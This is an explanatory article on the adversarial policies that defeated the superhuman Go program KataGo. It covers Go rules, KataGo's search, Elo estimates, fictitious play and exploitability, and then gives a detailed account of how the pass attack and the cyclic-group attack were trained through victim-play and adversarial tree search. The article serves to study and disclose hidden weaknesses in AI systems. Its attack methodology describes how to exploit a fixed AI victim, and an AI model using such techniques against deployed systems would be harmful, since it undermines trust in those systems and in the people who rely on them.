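# Adversarial policies against superhuman Go programs, and what they show about hidden gaps in AI competence

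## Go, KataGo and how its strength is measured

KataGo is a free, open-source program for the board game Go, and in ordinary games it plays far better than any human. In 2022 researchers trained a program that beats KataGo in nearly every game, even though the new program loses to human beginners.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports the result and calls the weaker program an adversarial policy, or adversary, meaning a player trained to beat one particular opponent, the victim, through legal moves alone. An adversary can beat its victim without playing Go well in general. This one steers the game towards a kind of position that KataGo misjudges but most amateurs judge correctly. Understanding how that can happen requires some of the rules of Go and a basic idea of how KataGo picks its moves.

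### The rules

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a 19-by-19 grid. Black goes first. Stones do not move afterwards, but the opponent can capture them. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines (not diagonally) form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When a player fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. In the diagram, X is a black stone, O a white stone and each asterisk a liberty.

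```
. . . . . . . . .
. . * . . . X . .
. * X * . X O * .
. . * . . . X . .
. . . . . . . . .
```

The lone black stone on the left has four liberties. The white stone on the right has only one, so Black can capture it on the next move. Go players call this atari.

Much of the fighting in Go is about life and death, meaning whether a surrounded group can survive. A group with two separate enclosed empty points, called eyes, is alive because the opponent would have to fill both to capture it, and a stone played into either one would have no liberties. A group is dead if it can't make two eyes, break out, or capture the stones around it. Players often leave dead stones on the board, since removing them takes moves and doesn't change the result. A strong player can tell that a group is dead long before anyone captures it.

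Most of the successful attacks on KataGo involve one unusual shape, the cyclic group. Its stones connect into a closed loop around other stones:

```
. . X X a X X . .
. X O O O O O X .
. X O X X X O X .
. X O X b X O X .
. X O X X X O X .
. X O O O O O X .
. . X X X X X . .
```

White's sixteen stones form the loop, which has one liberty, at *a*. The eight black stones inside it also have one, at *b*. If it is Black's turn, playing at *a* captures the loop. If it is White's turn, playing at *b* captures the eight stones and makes the loop safe. Anyone who can count liberties will find either move. Positions from real games are larger and looser, and the decisive mistake can come many moves before the capture, but the defence is much the same. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out that a person could beat the main cyclic attacks they studied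 by capturing the inside stones in time, because those stones have few liberties and no way to gain more.

Some captures allow an immediate recapture that restores the position before the first capture, so the two players could repeat the exchange forever. The ko rule forbids that recapture. Superko, a broader rule, forbids any move that recreates an earlier position in the game.

A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each player gets one point for every point of the board that they occupy or surround, and White gets a few extra points, called komi, for moving second. Before scoring, human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them. Computers mostly use the Tromp-Taylor rules, which score the board as it stands, so a few hopeless enemy stones can keep a player from scoring a large area. Wang and colleagues used a version of these rules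 common in KataGo's training, which removes enemy stones only where an algorithm can prove the area safe even if its owner passes from then on. Under such rules, a player who passes too early can lose a game that any human referee would say they had won.

Amateur grades start in the kyu range, which counts down from about 30 for a newcomer to 1, and continue in the dan range, which counts up. Professionals have a separate dan scale. The weaker player can start with handicap stones on the board to even out a game, and amateurs use roughly one stone for each grade of difference. Wang and colleagues judge that a professional who starts with nine extra stones would almost never lose to anyone, human or machine. They also put their strongest adversary on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's grade.

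### How KataGo chooses a move

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo. Its design follows AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Other strong programs also follow AlphaZero's design. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) lists Facebook's ELF OpenGo and the community project Leela Zero as reimplementations of DeepMind's systems. All of these programs combine a neural network with a search.

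In the 2019 version, the network's input describes the current position with 18 yes-or-no features for every point on the board, including the colour of any stone there, the last five moves, and whether the stone's group has exactly one, two or three liberties. No feature marks a group that closes into a loop, so the network has to learn in training how a loop affects a group's safety. Most of its layers are convolutional. Each of these combines information only from neighbouring points, so it takes many layers to combine information from distant parts of the board. Wu added a few layers that pool information from the whole board at once.

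The two outputs that matter for play are the policy head, which gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value head, which estimates the chance of winning from the current position. Other outputs predict the final score and the owner of each point, and Wu found that training the network to make these predictions speeds up learning. KataGo normally runs a Monte Carlo tree search before choosing a move, but it can also play from the policy head alone, without reading ahead.

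The search builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. It starts from the current position and, at each step down the tree, follows the move *c* with the highest score:

```
score(c) = V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √(sum of N over all moves) / (1 + N(c))
```

Here V(c) is the average value of the positions examined so far after move *c*, P(c) is the probability from the policy head, and N(c) is the number of times the search has followed that branch. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the policy head rates as likely but the search has so far tried little. When the search reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it, runs the network on it and updates the averages along the path, which completes one visit. After a set number of visits, KataGo generally plays the move that the search followed most often.

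More visits normally mean stronger play, and the number used per move varies widely. Wu's test games used 1,600 visits per move. Wang and colleagues report that ten million visits take more than an hour per move, even on high-end consumer hardware.

The formula also shows how much the search depends on the network. Suppose the policy head gives one move a probability of 0.9 and another 0.001, and the second move's provisional value is lower by 0.1. With Wu's constant of 1.1, the search first tries the second move after about 10,000 visits. If that move is the only one that saves a group, a search of ordinary length will miss it. If the value head is wrong, the search can reach the right position and still misjudge it. With unlimited visits neither error would matter, because the search would reach the end of every line of play, but no computer can do that for Go.

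### How KataGo learned

KataGo trains without human games, starting from a network that plays at random. It plays against itself, with the search choosing moves for both sides. Random noise in the move probabilities makes the search try some unlikely moves. Training then adjusts the policy head to predict the moves the search preferred, and the value head to predict the winner of each game. Because the search usually plays better than the policy head alone, each round makes the network slightly stronger, which also strengthens the search in the next round.

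Wu's main run lasted 19 days on at most 28 Nvidia V100 chips and produced 4.2 million games. Volunteers later continued the training with donated computing. Wang and colleagues attacked the strongest network available in 2022. They estimate that training it took at least 15,881 V100 GPU-days, where one GPU-day is one chip running for a day. By then KataGo had played more than 56 million games.

Nearly all of that experience comes from positions that KataGo's own play tends to produce. KataGo's developers knew before the attacks that this leaves gaps. Early versions mishandled the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult opening sequence, so the developers added positions from it to the training by hand. Tseng and colleagues report that KataGo's training came to start about 14% of its games from chosen positions that self-play rarely reaches, but choosing positions this way can only cover gaps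 that someone has already noticed.

### The evidence that KataGo is superhuman

Go players and programmers express strength in Elo ratings. Only the difference between two ratings matters. A player who is *d* points ahead should win a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the games, which is about 76% for a 200-point lead and about 91% for a 400-point lead.

Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's strength relative to human players indirectly, through a chain of matches between programs that starts with ELF OpenGo. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) reported that ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four top professionals, who ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world at the time. From that record, Wang and colleagues assumed that ELF OpenGo, at 80,000 visits per move, would beat the world's best player at least 90% of the time. They then added and subtracted the rating differences between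 programs to place KataGo on the human scale.

| Player | Visits per move | Estimated Elo | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top human, 2022 | – | 3,845 | public rating list |
| ELF OpenGo, prototype | 80,000 | 4,245 | 400 points for an assumed win rate of 90% |
| ELF OpenGo, final | 80,000 | 4,395 | 150 points above the prototype |
| KataGo, 2019 network | 80,000 | 4,395 | narrow match win over ELF OpenGo, counted as a tie |
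| KataGo, 2019 network | 1,600 | 3,561 | 834 points off for less search |
| KataGo, 2022 network | no search | 2,738 | 27 wins in 3,200 games against the row above |
| KataGo, 2022 network | 8 | 3,063 | 325 points for search |
| KataGo, 2022 network | 512 | 4,500 | 1,762 points for search |

On this estimate, the 2022 network without search plays like a weak professional. Beyond about 128 visits it is stronger than the best human, and at 512 visits it leads by some 650 points, which corresponds to winning about 98% of games. The KGS Go server provides an independent check at the lower end of the scale. Bots running a slightly earlier KataGo network without search ranked alongside players from the European top 100 there. That comparison is rough, since people play more casually online and can face the same bot repeatedly until they find what works.

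Tseng and colleagues later put the superhuman threshold lower, at 64 visits, for newer and stronger networks. They estimate that KataGo's December 2023 network rates 3,951 points with 64 visits, compared with the highest-ever human rating of 3,877. Their calculation starts from the same 2,738 points for the 2022 network without search, so it builds on the earlier calculation and does not independently confirm it.

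The least certain part of the chain is its anchor, a run of twenty straight wins. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, that record is statistically compatible with a true win rate as low as 83%. That rate would mean a lead of about 277 points instead of 400, which would lower every program in the table by roughly 120 points. KataGo at 512 visits would still be more than 500 points above the top human. At the 4,096 or more visits that feature in the main attacks, it would remain superhuman even if the error were several times larger.

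A deeper assumption is that ratings are transitive, meaning that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A beats C by the margin that the two gaps add up to. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate depends on this. The assumption is fair for the players in the table, but none of them had trained specifically to beat KataGo. The adversary does not fit on the scale, because its wins over KataGo would give it a rating above 5,000 while its games against the public give it 17 kyu.

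### Average-case and worst-case performance

An Elo rating averages over the games used to calculate it, so it measures average-case performance, which is how well a system does in the situations it usually meets. Worst-case performance is how badly the system does in situations chosen to defeat it. The average can be excellent and the worst case terrible if the bad situations are rare. For example, if a program collapses in a kind of position that turns up in one ordinary game out of a million, the collapse has no visible effect on its rating, even though an opponent who can bring that position about every time will always win.

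Go has around 10^172 possible positions and nobody can compute perfect play, so every program, including KataGo, makes mistakes that a perfect opponent would punish. The mistakes that the adversary provokes are ones that club players avoid without effort, although one could reasonably have expected a superhuman program's remaining mistakes to be so subtle that only a still stronger player could exploit them. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019 to practise against and to analyse their own games, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before.

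Jagged competence is a name for this mixture of very high ability at some tasks and failure at others that people find easy. It causes problems for an overseer, a person or system that has to judge whether another system's output is reliable. People usually infer one skill from another, which works for human Go players because anyone who beats professionals can also tell when a large group is about to die. The inference fails for KataGo, and an overseer who only counted its wins would have had no reason to suspect this.

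## Theory: why strong average play need not hold against every opponent

### The case for expecting robustness

There were good reasons to expect a program as strong as KataGo to make only subtle mistakes. Self-play looks like a built-in search for weaknesses. If one version of a program neglects the corners, the next version wins by taking them, and the version after that has to learn to defend them. Wang and colleagues partly agree. They expect self-play to have found and removed any easily discovered exploit.

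In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy in such a game can expect at least the value of the game, meaning the expected result under perfect play, against any opponent.

In 1951 George Brown proposed fictitious play as a simple way to find an equilibrium. Two players meet over many rounds, and in each round both choose the best reply to the mixture of moves the other has played so far. Julia Robinson soon proved that in zero-sum games the players' average strategies converge to equilibrium, as Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) recount in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*. An idealised form of self-play therefore converges to a strategy that nobody can exploit.

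### Rock-paper-scissors by hand

Rock-paper-scissors shows what the proof guarantees and how little of that guarantee applies to simpler kinds of self-play. The table gives the score of the player who chooses the row.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Suppose each new version of a rock-paper-scissors program trains only to beat the previous one. Version 1 plays rock, version 2 paper, version 3 scissors, and version 4 rock again. Each new version beats its predecessor in every game, so the record looks like steady progress, but version 4 is the same as version 1 and loses to version 2.

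Under fictitious play the players reply to the whole history instead. Let both start with rock and settle ties in favour of rock, then paper. Paper is the best reply to a single rock, and they play it for three rounds. The history now holds one rock and three papers. Scissors would have scored 3 − 1 = 2 against it and paper only 1, so both players switch to scissors and stay there for five rounds. By then rock has caught up, because it would have beaten five scissors and lost to three papers, and the cycle starts again with a longer run. Yuanhao Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, gives formulas for the counts, which produce these figures:

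| Rounds | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best reply's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.22 |
| 900 | 280 | 300 | 320 | 0.022 |
| 90,000 | 29,800 | 30,000 | 30,200 | 0.0022 |

The shares approach one third each, which is the equilibrium, and the best reply gains less and less. But in every round, each player still makes a predictable move that an informed opponent could beat. Robinson's guarantee covers the average over the whole history, not the latest version.

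Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, built this averaging into a learning program. One network learns the best reply to the opponents' past play, and a second learns to imitate the average of the program's own past replies. In Leduc poker, which uses only six cards, the method approached equilibrium while ordinary reinforcement learning diverged. KataGo has no second network to average its past play, and it chooses moves using its newest version.

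Go suits self-play better than these games do in one respect. Both players see the whole board and move in turn, so a perfect player does not need to mix strategies at random. Self-play in Go could in principle end at a single unbeatable strategy, but real training stops far short of that.

### What real training leaves out

A proof that fictitious play converges does not establish how fast it converges. In rock-paper-scissors, playing a hundred times as many rounds cuts the best reply's gain to a tenth, and in 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that fictitious play is at least this fast in every zero-sum game. Wang refuted this with a game in which each player has ten moves to choose from. Abernethy and colleagues then constructed games in which convergence is arbitrarily slow. In their game with 76 moves to choose from, halving the best reply's gain takes about 256 times as many rounds. These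 artificial games don't show that fictitious play would be slow in Go. But fictitious play also needs a best reply, or something close to it, in every round, and nobody can compute one for Go.

KataGo learns from a large but finite number of games against itself, rather than from best replies to its play. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) describes how this kind of training narrows the experience of AlphaZero, on which KataGo's design is based. AlphaZero starts every game from the opening position and samples varied moves only in the first few turns, so it explores the later parts of the game thinly. When Trudeau and Bowling instead started games from an archive of positions seen earlier in training, their program learned faster in Connect Four and 9-by-9 Go.

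KataGo starts some games from positions its developers chose by hand, but it also varies its starting positions in other ways. According to *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026), it begins some games after several moves sampled at random from its own policy head, and others from slightly altered positions from past games. Both methods build on moves that KataGo already tends to play.

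Both players in a self-play game also have the same blind spots. Suppose that the network wrongly evaluates a certain kind of group as safe. It then doesn't protect the group when defending and rarely spends moves trying to capture it when attacking. The group survives, which seems to confirm the evaluation, and only an accident would correct the error. For example, if the capture took ten moves in the right order and the attacker played each with a probability of 1 in 100, the full sequence would occur once in 10^20 attempts. KataGo's whole training comprised fewer than 10^8 games. Search improves those odds only when it can reach a position that the network evaluates correctly.

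Chess programs offer some evidence that this happens. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) studied puzzles that defeat strong chess programs although people can solve most of them. They argue that self-play settles on one nearly optimal way of playing, which can generalise badly to new situations. To test this, they trained a team of AlphaZero players with a reward for reaching different positions from one another. The team solved significantly more puzzles than ordinary AlphaZero on five difficult sets. It was also modestly stronger in normal games, by about 50 Elo points, when a selection method chose which member played.

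### Non-transitive games

The rock-paper-scissors program that trained only against its last version failed because results in that game go round in a circle. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, point out that self-play, like the Elo scale, relies on transitivity: a version that beats the latest one must also beat all the earlier ones. They proved that the results in any symmetric zero-sum game split into two parts:

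```
result(v, w) = f(v) − f(w) + c(v, w)
```

Here *v* and *w* are players, and the result is positive if *v* tends to win. The function *f* works like a rating. The cyclic part *c* averages to zero for each player over all opponents, so any advantage it gives a player against one opponent is offset by disadvantages against others.

The formula explains why a rating can miss an attack altogether. If an adversary always beats KataGo, KataGo always beats a certain amateur, and the amateur always beats the adversary, then each player wins one pairing and loses the other, so *f* is the same for all three. A rating list made from these games would predict an even contest in every pairing, although the same player always wins it.

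Balduzzi and colleagues also warn that a player that seems weaker than another in every way may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. Before 2022, anyone comparing KataGo with a 17-kyu program would have had good reason to think KataGo was simply better.

### The spinning-top prediction

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argued in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that cycles might matter only among weak players. They picture all the strategies for a game as a spinning top, with height representing strength and width representing the amount of cycling. It is narrow at the bottom, where strategies lose to nearly everything, and wide at middling strength. It narrows again towards perfect play, where style matters less and skill decides almost everything.

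Czarnecki and colleagues proved that the wide part of the spinning top exists. For Go, the proof uses deliberately odd strategies. Each player first places stones on its own half of the board in an order that encodes an identifying number. Both then consult a fixed table of who should beat whom, and the player it marks as the loser loses on purpose. With about 180 points on each side, there are enough orders to build a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. All of these strategies play poorly, so they place them around the middle of the top.

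The narrowing towards the top is a hypothesis, which they supported with experiments. For each of several games, they generated about 1,000 programs by varying the amount of search and the random seed, then played them against each other. For Go, they used only 3 by 3 and 4 by 4 boards. Groups of strategies that counter one another were largest at middling strength and shrank quickly above it, though they did not vanish even among the strongest programs. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) later found the same pattern in online games between people. *JiangJun* (2023) also found it in more than 10,000 games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Cycles there were most common among players who won 40% to 60% of their games.

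If the hypothesis holds for KataGo, a program that regularly beats it should be among the strongest players, and so should also beat professionals and amateurs. Wang and colleagues interpret the hypothesis this way, and their adversary is a counterexample.

The earlier evidence did not rule out such an adversary. None of the sampled board-game programs had been trained to beat one particular opponent, and the human records come from people playing to win against whoever they meet. Such data can show how often cycles arise among ordinary players, but not whether a specialised counter-strategy exists. The theory also allows for one. Czarnecki and colleagues sort strategies into groups by strength and prove only that a stronger group, as a whole, at least breaks even against a weaker one. A single member can still lose to a weaker strategy. They also warned that a learning algorithm set up to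 beat a given opponent may find a very weak strategy that does so, and pointed to the exploits that people had found in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2. The spinning top may well describe ordinary competition in Go, but it does not guarantee that a fixed program will hold up against an opponent built to beat it.

### Exploitability

Game theorists measure worst-case performance by exploitability. The best response to a fixed player is the opponent strategy that does best against it, and exploitability is how much that strategy gains beyond the value of the game:

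```
exploitability(victim) = max over all opponents o of E[result of o against victim] − v
```

E is the expected result and *v* is the value of the game. A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players alternate colours. Each player has any advantage that one colour gives under perfect play in half the games, so *v* is 1/2 and exploitability lies between 0 and 0.5. The adversary won 97.3% of its 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, so KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.973 − 0.5 = 0.473, give or take about 0.01 for chance.

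KataGo's true exploitability was probably close to 0.5 all along, since a perfect player would presumably beat it almost every time. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) observe in *Approximate Exploitability* that a strong player with one losing line of play can be as exploitable as a player that always resigns, so it also matters how hard the exploit is to learn.

The figure is a lower bound because the formula takes the maximum over all opponents, and no single opponent can exceed that maximum. A successful attack therefore proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves very little, since a better attack may exist. Lisý and Bowling (2016) give an example from poker in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*. They tested a simple attack on a program that calls every bet. When the attack could only fold or call, it won nothing, although the best response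 would win about 50 big blinds per hand (a big blind is a compulsory opening bet). When larger bets were allowed, the same method won more than 30 big blinds per hand.

Lisý and Bowling also attacked leading programs from poker competitions. The top three programs of 2016 were separated from one another by less than 0.024 big blinds per hand. Yet the attack won several big blinds per hand from the programs they tested, whereas a player who folded every hand would lose only 0.75. *DeepStack* (2017) reports no discernible relationship between exploitability and head-to-head results in a simpler form of poker, where researchers can compute exploitability exactly. Poker involves hidden cards and bluffing, so these findings don't transfer directly to Go, but they show that a program can do well against other strong programs and still be highly exploitable.

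### Rare positions and clean records

An example with invented numbers illustrates the gap between average and worst-case performance. Suppose a program wins 90% of its games against a pool of strong players, but always loes from one type of position that arises in 1 game in 100,000. This lowers its win rate from 90% to 89.9991%, a drop of about 0.02 Elo points, which is too small to detect in any realistic number of rating games. Now suppose an opponent who is very weak at ordinary Go can create such a position in 97% of games. That opponent wins 97% of the time, and the program's exploitability is at least 0.47.

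Ruling out rare failures by testing longer against the same pool takes many games. If a failure occurs with probability *p* in each game, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent games is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives what statisticians call the rule of three, which says that after *n* games without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A clean record over 1,000 games therefore only rules out rates above about 0.3%. For the position in the example, a tester would have a 99% chance of seeing no failure in 1,000 games, and would need about 300,000 clean games to conclude that the rate is below 1 in 100,000.

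Even that conclusion holds only for opponents like those in the test, because the rule assumes that future games come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. If a new opponent makes the bad position *k* times as common, the bound on the failure rate rises to 3*k*/*n*. The opponent in the example makes it 97,000 times as common, so after 300,000 clean games the bound is 97%. If nobody knows what an opponent might do, *k* has no known limit, and a clean record of any length doesn't rule out losing every game to the next opponent.

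## Experiments that trained programs to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, because records of ordinary games could not show whether KataGo would hold up against such an opponent. They published a first attack in November 2022 and a much stronger one soon after, and presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2023. Earlier researchers had trained programs to defeat simulated robots in a similar way, but those robots performed below human level, and small changes in movement were often enough to make them lose. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

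### What the attacker can do

In the experiments' threat model (what the attacker knows and can do), the adversary plays one side of a normal game and can only place stones or pass. It has gray-box access, so it can run KataGo's network on any position and read the output, but it cannot see the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. KataGo stays the same throughout. A real attacker could also read the weights, since anyone can download KataGo, but a method that doesn't need them should also work on commercial Go programs, which buyers can run but not inspect.

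Lan and colleagues, also in 2022, got KataGo to play badly at under 50 visits by adding two chosen moves to the board. This is weaker evidence than a win through normal play, because the attacker has more power. Wang and colleagues object that anyone who can force moves on an opponent has easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

A program could beat KataGo by training for longer or searching deeper, so a high win rate alone is not enough to show that KataGo has a specific weakness. Wang and colleagues therefore also tracked how much compute was used to train the adversary and how much it searched. They also checked whether ordinary players could beat the adversary, which would complete a non-transitive cycle.

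### How the adversary trains

KataGo learned by playing against itself, but Wang and colleagues trained their adversary on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, a procedure they call victim-play. They trained the adversary's network only on positions where it was the adversary's turn, because training on KataGo's moves too would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

The adversary's network is much smaller than KataGo's and needs about a fiftieth of the computation to evaluate a position. Wang and colleagues started it from random weights because copying KataGo's would have broken the gray-box rule, and because they wanted it to explore unusual play instead of becoming another strong conventional player.

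The biggest change is to the search. KataGo's search predicts both players' moves with KataGo's own network, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy of itself. An adversary that searched this way would predict KataGo's moves with the adversary's network, as if the two played alike. Adversarial tree search therefore uses both networks. It works almost exactly like KataGo's search on the adversary's turns, but on KataGo's turns it runs KataGo's network and picks a move at random according to the policy head's probabilities. Only finished games and positions where the adversary is to move count towards the averages that guide the search.

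An example with invented numbers shows why adversarial search helps to find traps. Suppose a move wins 90% of the time if KataGo ignores the threat and never wins if KataGo defends, and KataGo's policy head gives the defence a probability of 3%. Once an ordinary search has found the defence, it assumes the opponent will play it and values the trap at close to 0. Adversarial search values the trap at 0.97 × 0.9, or about 0.87, and plays it.

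This version of the search is called variant S, for "sample". It predicts KataGo perfectly when KataGo plays without search, but underestimates KataGo when it does search. Variant R, for "recursive", runs a complete search for KataGo at each of KataGo's turns. This improves the prediction, but the computation required grows in proportion to KataGo's visits. An adversary using 600 visits against KataGo at 4,096 would need about 2.5 million network evaluations for a single move. Wang and colleagues therefore trained with variant S and used variant R only for a few comparisons.

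A random network loses almost every game against a strong program, so it has few wins to learn from. KataGo's training method helps because the network also learns to predict things like who will own each point, which it can learn from lost games. Wang and colleagues added a curriculum, a series of gradually harder opponents. KataGo's developers publish networks from its whole training history, so the adversary could start against an early one and move on when it won more than half its games. The longer of two curricula had 28 stages. In it, the adversary eventually reached the 2022 network, then played against that network as its search increased to 131,072 visits per move.

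### The pass attack

The first adversary trained only against KataGo without search. Training took 20.4 V100 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary then won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's 2022 network without search.

According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary secures one corner and leaves the rest of the board to KataGo. It also places some weak stones in KataGo's area that KataGo could easily capture. KataGo passes before capturing them, and the adversary then passes too, which ends the game.

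The scoring rules explain why KataGo loses. An empty area counts for a player only if it touches no enemy stones. Suppose Black's corner is worth 80 points and Black has 10 more stones scattered across White's side. White has 65 stones, and the other 206 points are empty. If those empty points are all connected, they touch stones of both colours and count for neither player. Black then wins by 90 to 71.5, including White's komi of 6.5, although White could have captured the ten stones and won easily.

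KataGo passed in 247 of 250 sampled games and lost all 247. It won the other three. When KataGo was one move away from losing by 86 points, its network predicted, on average, that it would win by about 134.

A little search stops this attack. At 8 visits per move, the adversary won 15% of games with variant S and 88% with variant R. At 16 visits, it won only 8% with variant R, and from 32 visits the attack failed completely.

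The first version of the paper reported a higher win rate, above 80% against KataGo with 64 visits, according to the abstract quoted in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* (2022), a thread on the Online Go Server forum. David Wu, KataGo's creator, tried to reproduce the result. A commenter in *adversarial policies beat professional level go ais*, a LessWrong discussion, relayed Wu's statement from a chat server that he could reproduce the mistake in the network alone but was "unable to replicate KataGo wanting to pass with even a tiny amount of search". Wang and colleagues later repeated their tests with settings closer to those of real matches and obtained the lower figures.

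### The dispute over scoring

Many Go players did not accept that KataGo had lost, since it would have won by a large margin under human scoring. One user in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* wrote of the researchers that "they just beat the server, or the ruleset". In a Reddit thread started by the user xutw21, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, who later became a co-author, questioned whether KataGo fully supported the rules in the paper. A LessWrong commenter argued that the result reflected well on KataGo, because it had played for what its human users care about and ignored a technicality.

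Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on. KataGo trains with many sets of rules, and its network receives the current rules as input. Wu estimates that between a few percent and 20% of the training games used the experiment's rules or close variants. The researchers had also turned off an optional setting that makes KataGo pass sooner as a courtesy to human opponents.

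Tony Wang, the paper's first author, wrote in the LessWrong discussion that KataGo's area in the sample games was not provably safe, so none of the area-scoring rules KataGo has ever supported would have removed the scattered stones and given it the win.

The effect of search is the best evidence for this reply. If KataGo had passed because it was playing by human conventions, a few extra visits would not have changed its choice. But with a few visits, the search checks what happens if both players pass and finds a loss, so KataGo plays on. This persuaded one Go player in the same discussion, who had dismissed the result as an artefact of the scoring system, that KataGo was playing badly in an unfamiliar situation.

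Another commenter raised a narrower objection that still holds. The network is meant to suggest moves for the search, not to play alone, and the search corrects this mistake almost immediately. Training the network to recognise such strange positions would use up capacity that could make KataGo stronger in realistic games. The commenter said Wu was untroubled by the attack for similar reasons. The pass attack therefore exposes a real error in KataGo's network, but it is weak evidence about KataGo as people normally use it.

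Another critic complained on Twitter that the finding was not new, since textbooks on multi-agent systems already explain that self-play can produce exploitable players. The researchers answered that most machine-learning experts they had spoken to beforehand expected the attack to fail.

### The fix and its side effect

Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo's code to stop it passing too early. The changed program may pass only when it has no legal moves left outside the territory enclosed by its pass-alive groups, which are groups the opponent could not capture even with unlimited moves in a row. It also may not play inside that territory, because a program that has to keep moving could otherwise fill in its own liberties until it lost the whole area.

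The pass adversary lost every one of more than 1,000 test games against the fixed program, which confirms that early passing had caused KataGo's defeats. The fix weakened KataGo only slightly. At 2,048 visits, the fixed version won 461 of 1,000 games against the original, a gap of about 27 Elo points. But the fixed version is tedious to play against because it keeps playing long after the result is clear.

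The fix also created a new weakness, which involves a kind of standoff called seki. In a seki, opposing groups share their last liberties, and whoever attacks first loses their own stones. In this diagram, the top row is the edge of the board and the outer stones of both colours are safe:

```
O X X a O O X
O X X b O O X
O X X X O O X
O O O O X X X
```

The seven black stones and six white stones in the middle share the liberties *a* and *b*. If Black plays at *a*, White plays at *b* and captures the black stones. If White plays at *a*, Black plays at *b* and captures the white ones. Both players should leave the position alone and pass when there is nothing else to do.

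The fixed program cannot pass in this situation, so it plays into the seki and loses its stones. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the original KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points, while the fixed version lost the same game by 25.5. The researchers discovered the problem when they trained an adversary starting from an early KataGo network instead of random weights. This adversary learned to create seki positions consistently and used them to beat the fixed program, but it lost to the original.

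### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues also trained a new adversary from random weights against the fixed program, using the longer curriculum. Their Go expert studied sample games from different stages of this training. At first the adversary won often against only the weakest network, and the expert could not identify a strategy. After about 220 million training steps, it was luring KataGo into building large groups with few liberties. KataGo often filled one of a group's last two liberties to keep its stones connected, and the adversary then captured the whole group. This strategy worked against KataGo without search, but almost never against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

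From about 270 million training steps, the adversary mostly targeted cyclic groups. It still struggled against KataGo with search, apparently because its traps became inescapable only a move or two before the capture, which was close enough for search to detect the threat. As training approached 500 million steps, the adversary learned to set traps that became inescapable earlier.

Results improved quickly. *Ars Technica article about go* (2022), a thread on the Go forum Life in 19x19, quotes the figures from December 2022, when the adversary won 77.6% of games against the original KataGo at 2,048 visits and 72.4% against the fixed one. The final version, after 545 million steps, did better still:

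| KataGo's visits per move | Wins against fixed KataGo | Wins against original KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 of 1,048 (100%) | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) |
| 4,096 | 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7%) | 973 of 1,000 (97.3%) |
| 1 million | – | 82% of 50 games |
| 10 million | – | 72% of 50 games |

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these games. Its results against the original KataGo show that the attack does not depend on a side effect of the fix. Wang and colleagues also checked that the adversary was not winning by the pass trick.

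With only 50 games at each of the two highest settings, the adversary's true win rate could plausibly be from about 69% to 91% at one million visits and from 58% to 84% at ten million. The difference between these two results may be chance, but the drop from 97.3% is too large for that. The games at ten million visits also split KataGo's search across 1,024 parallel threads, which tends to weaken play for a given number of visits. KataGo still lost most of those games, even though it examined about 17,000 times as many positions per move as the adversary.

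These results largely ended the argument about scoring, because the adversary now won by capturing a large group. One user in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* thought the first version had mostly deserved its harsh reception and called the new one "a redemption story". Human players soon learned to use the attack. KataGo's developers later trained it to resist this adversary, but *Beyond the Board* (2024) reports that new attacks succeeded against the improved versions.

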